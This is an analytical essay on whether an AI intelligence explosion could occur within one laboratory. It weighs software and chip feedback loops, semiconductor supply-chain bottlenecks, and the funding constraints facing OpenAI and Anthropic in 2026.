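*Effective compute* combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Forethought estimates how much software could improve by comparing AI training with human learning. It supposes that the first AI to match top human experts will need about 10^29 operations of training, against roughly 10^24 for a human being's learning. Matching the brain's efficiency would be a 100,000-fold gain, and Forethought guesses that a further ten-million-fold gain might be possible. These limits matter little for how an explosion begins, because the two gains together make a factor of 10^12, or about 40 doublings, and the 17-month example in the previous section reached ten times the starting pace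 after eight or nine.

The odds imply that if software alone turns out to be too weak, there is still an even chance that adding chip technology would produce acceleration, and a four-in-five chance that adding chip production would. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the production loop about an 80% chance of being strong enough by itself. The reasoning is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in their design makes the loop accelerate, unless raw materials run short. But these are odds that progress would accelerate eventually, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war. An explosion that includes chip production is the most likely to accelerate, but it is also the slowest to start and depends on the most outsiders.

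A single laboratory could carry out a software explosion. An AI-technology explosion would also need at least one company at each stage of making advanced chips, and those companies are spread over about five countries. They would have to keep their factories running and open them to new designs and processes, but they would not have to build more. Only a full-stack explosion depends on expanding the industry, which would also involve mines, builders and power producers.

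### How weak loops add up

Two feedback loops that are each too weak to make growth accelerate may be strong enough together. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of research sectors in which progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. In their model, growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if the combined strength of the feedback loops outweighs the diminishing returns to research.

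A version with only two sectors, far simpler than their model, shows how progress in one can make up for weak returns in the other. Let S be the quality of software and H the performance of chips. If AI does all the research in both sectors, research effort is proportional to S × H, so it grows at the sum of the two growth rates. At a steady pace, each sector grows at its own return to research, r, times the growth of that effort:

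growth of S = r(S) × (growth of S + growth of H)

growth of H = r(H) × (growth of S + growth of H)

Adding the two lines shows that the pace can stay steady only if r(S) + r(H) = 1. If the sum is higher, progress accelerates. For example, a software return of 0.7 and a chip return of 0.5 would each be too low alone to keep the pace steady, but they add up to 1.2, so progress would accelerate.

The chip return might well be that high. Forethought reports that each doubling of research inputs in computing hardware has historically produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Those inputs include equipment, physical experiments and thinking, and AI would multiply only the thinking. Even if thinking accounted for a tenth of the effect, the return would be about 0.5.

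The condition shows whether progress accelerates but not when. In the two equations, a better chip design immediately improves every chip in use. In reality it improves only the chips that factories make afterwards, while the old ones stay in the data centres. A takeoff of 17 months would leave time for about one round of chip improvements.

Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, this loop makes growth explode when each dollar that the economy spends on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. In the paper's simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. As before, infinite growth only marks the point where the equations break down. Strikingly little automation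 outside software was enough, but other sectors would still have to contribute for years, and only the last part of those six years would count as an explosion by the definition used here.

Tasks that AI cannot do, such as physical testing in chip research, would slow this down. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite such bottlenecks as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough. That condition may be hardest to meet in factories, where the work is physical. Cunningham and colleagues, whose calibration suggested that today's loops are too weak, leave modeling a separate hardware sector to future research.

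### More chips without more factories

The world's stock of AI chips can grow even if the chip industry does not expand. The world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, so each month's deliveries add about a tenth to the existing stock. If chip makers kept delivering at today's rate without building another factory, the stock would still double in about ten months, and the next doubling would take another twenty.

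Constant chip deliveries from an industry that isn't expanding might be enough for a laboratory with slightly weak returns. Suppose r is 0.83, the estimate for computer chess, and the laboratory keeps its share of the world's chips. With the other figures from the earlier example unchanged, its software progress would speed up by as much as 30% and would not drop below its starting pace for nearly four years. If r is 0.7, constant deliveries would hold the pace for only about ten months. Neither case would produce a fast explosion.

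Part of the growth in computing capacity already comes from better chips. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the number of AI chips produced doubles roughly every year. Capacity that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year, so if both figures are right, each year's chips must be about 1.6 times as powerful as the previous year's. Chip designers therefore contribute almost as much to this growth as factory builders do, and AI could speed up design sooner than any other part of the chain.

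A single laboratory can also grow by taking a larger share of existing chips, though its rivals could not all do the same. Forethought points out that most AI computing power and most frontier developers are in the United States, and that the owners of existing chips would control a software explosion. A laboratory with a tenth of the world's chips at its disposal could, in principle, double its capacity three times by buying or leasing chips from others. It would need a great deal of money and owners willing to sell or lease, but no new factories.

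### Along the supply chain

New chips pass through several stages before anyone can use them, and each stage has a different number of suppliers.

| Stage | Serious suppliers | Time to add capacity | Substitute in a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML alone for the most advanced kind | About three years for a new site | Upgrades to installed machines |
| Making advanced chips | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind | About a year and a half at best | Production lines that now serve phones |
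| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Years for a new plant | Production lines for ordinary memory |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, then Intel and specialist assemblers | Usually less than a chip factory | Other ways of joining the chips |
| Data centres | Many builders and operators | Often one to two years | Converted buildings, rented space |
| Grid connection | One local network operator | Often several years | On-site generators, a different location |

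The most advanced chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML makes these machines. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that ASML sold just 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026, for about €240 million each. CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026) reports that ASML plans to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and another 30% in 2028, but still expects to fall short of demand in both years. ASML broke ground on a large new site in September 2026, but will not complete the first phase until 2029. Some customers already want to place orders for 2030.

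If ASML stopped selling machines tomorrow, the effect on AI would take a long time to appear, despite the company's complete monopoly. Chip factories would keep making chips with the machines they have, adding to the stock in data centres every month. Losing ASML's servicing would matter sooner, because factories would gradually lose output without it. ASML earned €3.3 billion in the third quarter from servicing and upgrading installed machines.

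TSMC matters more immediately, because hardly any other company can make leading AI chips in quantity. If it stopped deliveries, the stock of the best chips would almost stop growing within months. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that TSMC has 13 chipmaking and packaging plants in development in Taiwan and five or six abroad. The company expects capacity for its newest chips, the two-nanometre family, to more than double in 2027. Even so, Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026) reports that TSMC's management still sees demand for AI chips far above what the company can supply.

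New companies could weaken that hold, though not soon. Elon Musk plans for his proposed Terafab to produce a test chip in mid-2027 and reach volume production in the second half of 2028, but he calls the schedule very uncertain. TSMC has discussed using the project's capacity but insists on operating any shared factory itself. For now, building more factories may not add another company that knows how to run them.

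High-bandwidth memory consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor, which supply it with data quickly enough to keep it busy. An AI processor is useless without this memory. The three companies that make it could partly replace one another, so no single one could halt the supply, but a shortage at all three would hold back the rest of the supply chain. ASML's sales suggest that they are expanding quickly. Tom's Hardware reports that memory makers accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter, and that ASML expects its sales to them to rise by about 75% in 2026. Until the new capacity is ready, they can shift production from ordinary memory, which leaves less for phones and computers.

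The finished processor and memory must then be joined in one package. The industry's usual choice for AI is TSMC's Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) describes demand for CoWoS as still strong and says TSMC has promised to provide enough. Some products have no ready substitute. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), an account of TSMC's October earnings call, reports that the company makes packages five times as large as the area a lithography machine can print at once. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, believes nobody else can yet do that in volume. TSMC therefore handles both chipmaking and packaging, and a problem at the company would affect both.

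Data centres are different because many firms can build them. In 2024 Musk's company xAI fitted out a disused factory in Memphis with 100,000 AI chips in about four months, running it partly on mobile gas turbines. This shows that a customer can get round a slow grid. But a few manufacturers make most of the world's large gas turbines and already have orders for years ahead, so generators would be of limited help if every laboratory wanted them at once. A laboratory can also choose a site with spare power. Power is therefore a tighter constraint in any one place than across the world, while the limits on chip making are the same wherever the chips are used.

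### Why suppliers build less than customers want

A chip maker pays for a factory years before it knows whether demand will last. Suppose, with invented figures, that a factory costs $20 billion and earns $30 billion over its lifetime if the AI boom continues, but only $5 billion if demand collapses. The company expects to break even if it puts the chance of a continued boom at 60%. If it puts the chance at 50%, it should not build, even if customers want every chip the factory could make.

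Customers would like chip makers to build factories even if some might sit idle, because a shortage may cause a laboratory to lose its lead over rivals, and the laboratory doesn't pay for idle factories. Some customers order more than they need when supply is short, hoping to get a larger share, so a cautious supplier treats their orders as inflated. A supplier with few competitors can also charge more while chips are scarce, which gives it less reason to expand quickly.

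Customers can change the calculation by sharing the risk. If they promised to pay the chip maker $10 billion in a collapse, the factory would be worth building as long as the chance of a boom was above one in three. Some customers seem to be sharing the risk already. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors that chip makers are signing more long-term commitments with their customers, and that these commitments have persuaded the chip makers to build faster.

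The danger is greater for suppliers further up the chain. A chip maker with 100 lithography machines that wants 130 next year buys 30. If it then decides that 130 are enough, it buys only replacements, even though its own sales haven't fallen. ASML's sales can therefore drop sharply when its customers merely stop expanding. That gives ASML a good reason to expand more slowly than its customers' orders suggest, and adding 30% a year when orders extend to 2030 is consistent with that.

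The evidence that TSMC is cautious about expanding is weaker than it first appears. In October 2026 the company raised its forecast of sales growth for the year from slightly over 40% to about 44%. It kept its investment budget at $60 billion to $64 billion, but it could hardly have spent much more before the end of the year. It plans to invest substantially more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years, and 张 reports that analysts' average forecast for 2027 is about $75 billion. Wei also spoke of "prudent" planning for 2027, but Exame connects the remark with weak consumer markets. Asked about capacity, he said that TSMC did not intend to leave business to others.

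Caution therefore slows expansion but has not stopped it. Whether that matters to an intelligence explosion depends on how soon new capacity could have an effect.

### If orders doubled today

Suppose customers doubled their orders for AI chips in October 2026 and money was no obstacle. Assume for simplicity that deliveries would otherwise have stayed at today's rate. Existing factories would then double the world's stock of AI compute in about ten months, with or without the new orders.

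The quickest of three possible ways to get the extra chips is to take over production lines that now make chips for phones and other products. If AI used half of the suitable lines (a hypothetical share), giving it the other half would double deliveries after about six months, allowing time to make, package and install the chips.

Another route is a new factory for which the company already has a site and machines on order. At its October meeting, TSMC announced an additional factory in the Taiwanese city of Tainan and said it plans volume production there in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement. Adding six months to make the chips brings the total to about 24 months. This estimate assumes that TSMC could do the same at many sites at once, because one factory would not double the world's output.

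If those sites needed more lithography machines than ASML can now make, the wait would be even longer. The first phase of ASML's expansion might open in mid-2029. Installing the machines and starting them up could then take up to a year, judging by TSMC's second Arizona factory, where the building is complete and volume production is due to start in the third quarter of 2027. With another six months to produce the chips, the extra compute would begin to arrive more than four years after the order.

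| Source of extra chips | First extra compute in use | Extra compute equals today's whole stock |
|---|---|---|
| Lines that now make other products | 6 months | 16 months |
| Many new factories with machines already on order | 24 months | 34 months |
| Factories that must wait for ASML to expand | About 4 years | About 5 years |

The extra compute from new factories would take 34 months to equal today's stock. By then existing factories would have more than quadrupled the stock, so the total would be only 23% higher than without the order. Doubling deliveries never quite doubles the total, because the total includes chips delivered before the doubling began.

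All these stages have to expand together, so the slowest one would determine the wait. For example, doubling the number of processors in use also requires twice as much memory and packaging, and data centers with enough power to run them.

New factories ordered at the start of a 17-month takeoff would therefore contribute nothing to it. Chip makers could help only by continuing to deliver chips and by favouring AI customers over others. If r is too low for that to be enough, there will probably be no fast explosion.

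### Whether AI could shorten the wait

Forethought expects AI to reduce these delays. In its *rapid* scenario, a software explosion increases effective compute at least a million-fold within months. The resulting systems improve technology so much that the chip loops start quickly, before the software gains have visibly levelled off. No obvious physical law prevents very fast production. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and each new fly has a new brain. Forethought takes this as evidence that machinery for making computing power could also copy itself quickly, though it notes that a fly's brain is much less flexible than a computer chip.

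Some of the delays look easy to shorten. A factory can often start printing a new chip design straight away, so faster design work would bring better chips sooner. Getting more output from existing machines would help too. ASML plans to relieve the shortage partly by upgrading machines already in factories and selling faster versions, and its finance chief, Roger Dassen, expects these measures to increase customers' capacity significantly. An AI that found further improvements of this kind could raise output without waiting for construction.

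Building and testing are harder to speed up. Suppose planning, design and finding faults take 10 of the 24 months in the factory example, and AI cuts this to one month. The wait falls only to 15 months, because the builders still have to put up the factory and every wafer still has to go through the production process. To save much more, AI would have to change the physical process, and then someone would have to build and test the new one.

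Recent technology gives some idea of how long testing takes. TSMC began volume production of two-nanometre chips in late 2025, and they still made up only 8% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. ASML already sells a more precise generation of its extreme ultraviolet machines, but TSMC plans to adopt it only in 2030, when Wei expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough. Part of that delay is a commercial choice, and a company that valued speed above cost could take more risks. But it would still get few chips from an untested process that ruined most of its wafers.

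To shorten construction within a 17-month takeoff, AI would have to become vastly better at engineering before any of the new factories opened, using only existing chips and those that existing factories were still delivering. A software loop strong enough for that would already have produced much of the explosion, so new factories would extend it instead of making it possible. If the loop were weaker, AI could help with construction only gradually, as the work went on.

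Forethought's *bumpy* scenario lies between these cases. Software improves a thousand-fold in a burst and then slows, leaving very capable systems with too few chips to improve much further. The later explosions start somewhat slowly because chip technology and factories take time to develop and build. During that time, the number of willing suppliers would matter far more than during the burst. A laboratory with the world's best AI could design a better chip, but it would still need TSMC to make it.

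## Whether investors must keep paying

Chip makers and data-centre builders expand only if investors, lenders or customers are willing to pay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. If a laboratory had to keep raising money on this scale throughout a takeoff, it would need sustained effort from its investors as well as from other outsiders.

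### The economic argument

The argument that economics would hold back a single laboratory has four steps:

1. A leading developer spends more than it earns, so it must keep raising money.
2. The investors and cloud companies that supply the money and chips can therefore influence what it does.
3. To satisfy them it has to earn revenue, which takes computing power and managers' time away from its own research.
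4. With less computing power for research, its AI improves more slowly, and so does the automation of that research.

Events at OpenAI give the argument some support. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days, helped by the backing of Microsoft, a major investor and the company's supplier of computing power. OpenAI later tried to depend less on Microsoft by building its own data centres, but it needed SoftBank's money and Oracle's servers to do so. People who make this argument usually accept that it would weaken once AI far surpassed human abilities, but they claim that the need for money would slow progress towards that point.

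The scenario *AI 2027* assumes almost the opposite. Its leading company never makes a profit, because it spends its revenue on more computing power, yet it can raise practically unlimited capital. Only the US government could stop it. The scenario relied on a forecast by the research company FutureSearch that OpenAI's revenue could reach $100 billion a year by mid-2027. FutureSearch expected most of this to come from renting out AI agents, at $2,000 a month for a general office worker, $10,000 for a software engineer and $20,000 for a researcher. It left out revenue from selling other firms access to the models, which it considered too uncertain.

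There were good reasons to doubt this in 2025. Competition between AI companies could push the price of an AI engineer far below a human engineer's salary. An AI company also needs more computing power for each additional user, whereas an online video service can add viewers very cheaply. And other firms might need years to fit AI into their work before they would pay much for it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

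The latest figures support the doubts about OpenAI much better than doubts about the industry. Anthropic's figures come from the prospectus it filed with US regulators before going public in November 2026. OpenAI's come from press reports, which cite investor documents and unnamed people.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
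| Operating loss | $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Revenue at an annual rate | About $50 billion at the end of September | About $68 billion (four times the quarter) |
| Origin of the figures | Press reports | Company filing |

Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives Anthropic's results. Anthropic's much larger net loss, about $104 billion over nine months, comes mostly from non-cash changes in the accounting value of notes that convert into shares. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) takes the lower estimate of OpenAI's loss from reports of an investor presentation. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, attributes the higher estimate to the *Financial Times*.

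Reports in September put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $70 billion. Documents that OpenAI shared with its backers put it close to $50 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). A person familiar with the matter said the higher figure counted gross revenue from partnerships, to ease comparison with Anthropic. Annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). OpenAI would have to double that in about seven months to match the FutureSearch forecast.

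Anthropic is much closer to $100 billion. Its revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters, and one more quarter of growth at that rate would bring it there. That revenue also came from a different kind of product than FutureSearch expected. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that customers mainly pay by how much they use the models, and that Anthropic expects this to continue. So the forecast may turn out about right on how much a leading developer earns, but wrong about which developer and which product.

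Serving customers has also become much more profitable than sceptics expected. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to run its models for customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Subtracting marketing costs and fees to sales partners leaves 66 cents.

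This income isn't secure. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in one quarter to 47% in the next, and its five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that customers can leave at any time, but Anthropic would still owe its computing bills. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything, roughly one and a half times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

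The first step of the economic argument therefore fits OpenAI well, because the company spends about two dollars for each dollar it earns. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), citing people familiar with its finances, reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. The step fits Anthropic poorly, at least for now, because Anthropic could roughly cover its current operations from revenue and needs outside money mainly to grow.

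### What investors and suppliers can demand

Investors have limited control over a laboratory that depends on their money. An investor who buys new shares can later sell them to another investor, but cannot ask the laboratory for the money back. Investors' influence comes mostly from the laboratory's need to raise more money, so a laboratory that has just raised a great deal can ignore them for longer.

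Anthropic is in that position. It had $131 billion on hand before its share sale (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). It then raised about $79.4 billion from the sale (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*) and $26 billion from a separate sale of shares to a few companies, for a total of about $236 billion. The founders also hold a special class of shares, which Mowshowitz expects will let them largely run the company indefinitely. After the sale, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that Anthropic would not bend to business pressure over safety, though a falling share price has not yet tested that promise.

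Suppliers have more power over the laboratory than investors do, because they can stop delivering something it uses every day. Some suppliers are also investors. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists the companies that provided the $26 billion: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All of them make chips or sell computing power, so they can expect to get some of their investment back as orders.

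They also help laboratories borrow. In one arrangement, a company set up for the purpose buys AI chips that Google designed and leases them to Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* reports that investors led by the asset manager Apollo have committed to lend the company $34.5 billion, which they release in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans. If Anthropic fails to pay, the lenders can claim the equipment, and Broadcom, which supplies it, covers part of the loss. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts Broadcom's guarantee at $29 billion.

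Such arrangements bind the parties for years. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic can leave most of its large computing contracts only if the supplier breaks the terms or delivers late. One exception is its contract with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company and a rival developer, which either side can end with 90 days' notice from early 2027. At full delivery, this contract will cost $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its computing in an average month of the third quarter. A competitor could therefore cut off a large part of Anthropic's computing power in much less time than most proposed takeoffs would take.

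It is doubtful that investors would use their influence to slow research. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as describing a business plan built around "closing the loop", in which AI improves AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. People who bought shares on the basis of that plan might want more computing power to go to internal research, whereas the economic argument assumes that they would push for sales. Either seems possible, depending on how soon they expect the research to make money.

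Investors became more cautious in the autumn of 2026, which lowered AI companies' share prices and valuations but has not so far cut off their funding. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) describes a worldwide fall in AI shares, as investors questioned whether trillions spent on data centres would pay off quickly enough and higher interest rates made borrowing more costly. Yet Meta was still trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX agreed a $40 billion deal with Apollo to lease AI chips and servers. According to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026), OpenAI raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, somewhat below the $1.4 trillion it had been discussing.

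### Whether customers take computing power from research

A chip can't serve customers and run experiments at the same time. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* described this as the industry's central problem, since the more customers a laboratory wins, the more it spends on serving them. Anthropic's customers were facing usage limits and outages because demand exceeded its server capacity.

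The amount of computing power involved is smaller than the argument needs. Tom's Hardware divides the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 as follows:

| Use | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | 27% at most |
| Free access, estimated | Up to $0.64 billion | Up to 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, estimated | At least $5.93 billion | At least 66% |

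A year earlier, paying customers used up to 44%. If Anthropic had dropped every customer and used all its chips for research, its computing power for research would have grown by at most about 50%. That would help, but it is a one-time gain and small compared with the changes an explosion involves.

Customers also pay for research. After the cost of serving them, partner fees and marketing, Anthropic kept about $10.8 billion of the revenue from those six months, nearly twice the cost of all the computing in the last row of the table. Over several years, then, customers fund far more research than they displace. This might not hold during a takeoff of a few months, because the laboratory might not be able to buy chips in time. Anthropic says that demand already exceeds its available computing power, and that it bought the capacity it uses now 12 to 18 months ahead. It can rent more at short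 notice, but at a higher price. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that $5 billion of such short-term capacity was a main cause of the third-quarter loss.

A laboratory with plenty of cash and a takeoff under way would thus have a reason to turn customers away. This reverses the third step of the argument, because earning revenue holds back research only while the laboratory needs the money.

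Managers' time is harder to measure. Preparing a share sale, negotiating with lenders and reassuring large customers all take time that managers would otherwise spend directing research. That might slow a laboratory whose executives choose the experiments, but it would matter less once AI systems chose most of them.

### How models treat investors

Two well-known models of AI and growth include investment explicitly. One, in Tom Davidson's 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, treats AI progress as growth in effective compute. In this model, spending on AI grows faster once AI becomes useful enough for investors and governments to notice its value. AI meanwhile takes over more of the research on software and chips, which adds to the acceleration.

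Davidson estimates the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. His median is 2.9 years, and he gives an 80% chance that the time is between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Most of this period comes before the takeoff as defined here, so his model is most informative about investors during the approach to full automation, when their money matters most.

The table gives a much simplified calculation, with invented figures, of how long it takes to go from 20% to full automation. The calculation assumes that this transition requires 10,000 times as much effective compute, that chips give 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year, and that software improves 2.5-fold each year. The table compares spending that triples every year with spending that stays level, and shows what happens if AI makes software progress four times as fast from the start.

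| | Spending triples every year | Spending stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Software progress at the ordinary pace | 4.0 years | 7.8 years |
| Software progress four times as fast | 1.8 years | 2.3 years |

If spending stops growing, the transition takes nearly four years longer at the ordinary pace of software progress and about six months longer with faster software. Investors therefore have the most influence over its speed when AI contributes least to its own improvement. The calculation assumes that software can keep improving without more computing power for experiments. If it can't, the bottom right figure is too low.

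Spending may also have less room to surge than it did in 2023, because investors have noticed AI's value and part of the increase that Davidson's model places in the transition has already happened. A laboratory that spends tens of billions of dollars a year will find it harder to triple its budget repeatedly than one that spends a hundred million.

Epoch AI's GATE model (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), released in 2025, treats investment as a decision instead of assuming a growth rate for it. The model links computing power to the share of tasks that AI can do, and that share to economic output. A planner divides the output between consumption and several kinds of investment, including AI, to get the best long-run result. Because the planner looks ahead, investment can rise well before AI has automated much work. The costs of rapid adjustment keep investment from rising all at once,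 and higher adjustment costs make the transition take longer.

Neither model includes an investor panic. In Davidson's, spending follows an assumed path, so investors do not reconsider after a bad quarter. GATE's planner invests based on the benefit to the whole economy, whereas real investors care about the share a company can keep as profit. Competition might pass most of the benefit to customers, in which case investors would fund less AI than the planner would. They might also fund more, if each wanted to own the winning company. The models show how much investment affects takeoff speed, but they are little help in predicting whether investors will keep providing it.

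### Whether rising spending rules out an explosion

El Louadi (2025) goes further in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, arguing that trends in spending and test scores fundamentally refute the idea of an intelligence explosion. If AI were improving itself, he reasons, each improvement should take less human effort and computation than the last. Instead, annual research and development spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on a test called MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025. He takes this as evidence that laboratories make progress by using ever larger inputs.

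MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, is a poor measure for this purpose because scores can't exceed 100%. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 answered about 44% of the questions correctly. From there, a gain of 16.1 points, as in 2021, removes 29% of the wrong answers. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached about 86%, so fewer than 14 points remained and no later year could have matched the 2021 gain in points, however fast AI improved. If the 2025 gain started from 88%, 3.6 points would remove 30% of the wrong answers, slightly more than in 2021. Some of the official answers are also wrong, which lowers the practical maximum further.

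El Louadi's spending figures are also a problem, because they come from several sources, including the investment trackers PitchBook and CB Insights, and cover much more than the work that raised the best MMLU score. Rival laboratories repeat one another's research, and many AI companies never try to build the most capable general model. Total spending can therefore rise quickly even if the cost of a given improvement at the leading laboratory does not.

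His test has a sounder version. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson described one AI researcher writing three papers in three months, with findings that double the number of AI researchers the same chips can run. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two researchers write them in two months, so progress speeds up even though each doubling takes more work. The chips are busy for two months instead of three, so the second doubling also uses less computation. If it took eight papers, it would last four months and use more computation than the first.

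Spending per unit of progress would therefore be a good indicator for a laboratory that had fully automated its research. If that spending kept rising while the laboratory's stock of chips stayed fixed, acceleration would have failed. But El Louadi's figures come from years when people did nearly all the research, and every model of the subject would predict rising costs under those conditions. The figures support only the conclusion that progress up to 2025 depended on growing outside investment. This agrees with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the feedback loops are still too weak to sustain an acceleration, but leaves open whether full automation would change that.

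### If new investment stopped

If investors and lenders refused AI companies all new money from the end of 2026, the chips already in data centres would remain. A laboratory could complete a takeoff with them only if they stayed useful for long enough and it could pay to use them.

Most AI chips should outlast an explosion of one to two years, though some will fail sooner. Suppliers seem to expect several years of use. Anthropic's leases of Google's chips through Broadcom last five years, and its contracts for Nvidia chips with Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda run until 2033 or 2034. El Louadi quotes the economist David McWilliams, who calls AI chips "digital lettuce" because they lose value so quickly. That is a serious danger for anyone who lends against them, but the chips lose value mostly because better ones appear, and a freeze would slow that. An old chip would still do as many calculations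 as before, and better software would get more out of each calculation.

Running a chip costs little compared with buying it. Suppose a chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server, and uses two kilowatts, including cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year of electricity costs about $1,400, or 3.5% of the purchase price. A laboratory that owned its chips and data centres could therefore keep going on a small fraction of its present budget. One that rents must pay much more, because the rent also has to repay whoever bought the chips.

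Anthropic is a demanding example because it rents most of its computing. It spent about $17.5 billion in the third quarter, including about $10 billion on computing. Its contracts commit it to $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026, and EconoTimes puts the total through the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion. If that total includes the first year and Anthropic spreads the rest evenly, it will owe about $117 billion a year after that, through 2030. The following estimates start from the $236 billion in cash calculated above and assume that costs other than computing stay at about $30 billion a year.

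| Computing power | Revenue | How long the cash lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Today's chips only | Stays at the third-quarter rate | Decades |
| Today's chips only | None | 3.4 years |
| All chips under contract | Stays at the third-quarter rate | 3.6 years |
| All chips under contract | None | 1.9 years |

The second row is close to the case of the isolated laboratory. A 17-month explosion, like the one in the earlier example, would cost Anthropic about $99 billion, and the company could pay its bills for twice that long. Even in the last row, it could pay them for 23 months. These rough estimates are too pessimistic because the other costs include partner fees that would disappear with the customers, but Anthropic might lose the chips it rents on short-term contracts.

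The two rows with contracted chips also show that a freeze would take effect slowly. Suppliers have promised deliveries years ahead, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Anthropic could not avoid paying about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion in commitments. The lenders behind the Broadcom leases expect to pay out about $24 billion by the summer of 2027. If everyone honoured existing agreements, a laboratory could keep adding chips well into a takeoff that began after new investment had stopped. But some suppliers would need to borrow to deliver, so a freeze that included them would stop part of this growth much sooner.

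OpenAI would be in more trouble. At its expected rate for 2027, it would use up about $57 billion during a 17-month takeoff, and the $11 billion it recently raised would last about three months. It would have to halve its costs for its third-quarter revenue to cover them. It could save a good deal by cancelling expansion, which a takeoff on existing chips would not need, but it might also have to give up some of the computing power it already rents. A company in that position might be unable to finish a takeoff without more money from investors.

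An investment freeze would do the most damage before AI could do all the research. Without new money, a laboratory could still use the chips it had ordered, but it could order few more, and its cash might not last the years needed to finish automating research. A general freeze would also leave some chips without users. The Information has already reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If weaker companies gave up their leases, a laboratory with money in reserve could rent their chips cheaply and increase its computing power even as total investment fell.

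## Whether a laboratory needs its rivals' ideas

A laboratory gets ideas from outside, as well as chips and money. Its researchers read other groups' papers, study rival products and bring knowledge from earlier jobs. Gains that one developer makes from another's research are called *spillovers*. If most of a laboratory's progress comes from spillovers, losing them could prevent a fast explosion there even if it has plenty of chips and money.

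### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in a series of blog posts in late 2008 and in person in 2011. Yudkowsky predicted a "fast, local" increase in one AI's capability. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him explaining that fast meant weeks or hours, and that he expected the result to be far smarter than anything else around. That claim is more extreme than the one at issue here. Even if Hanson is right that no obscure project will overtake the world in weeks, a leading laboratory might still compress years of progress into months.

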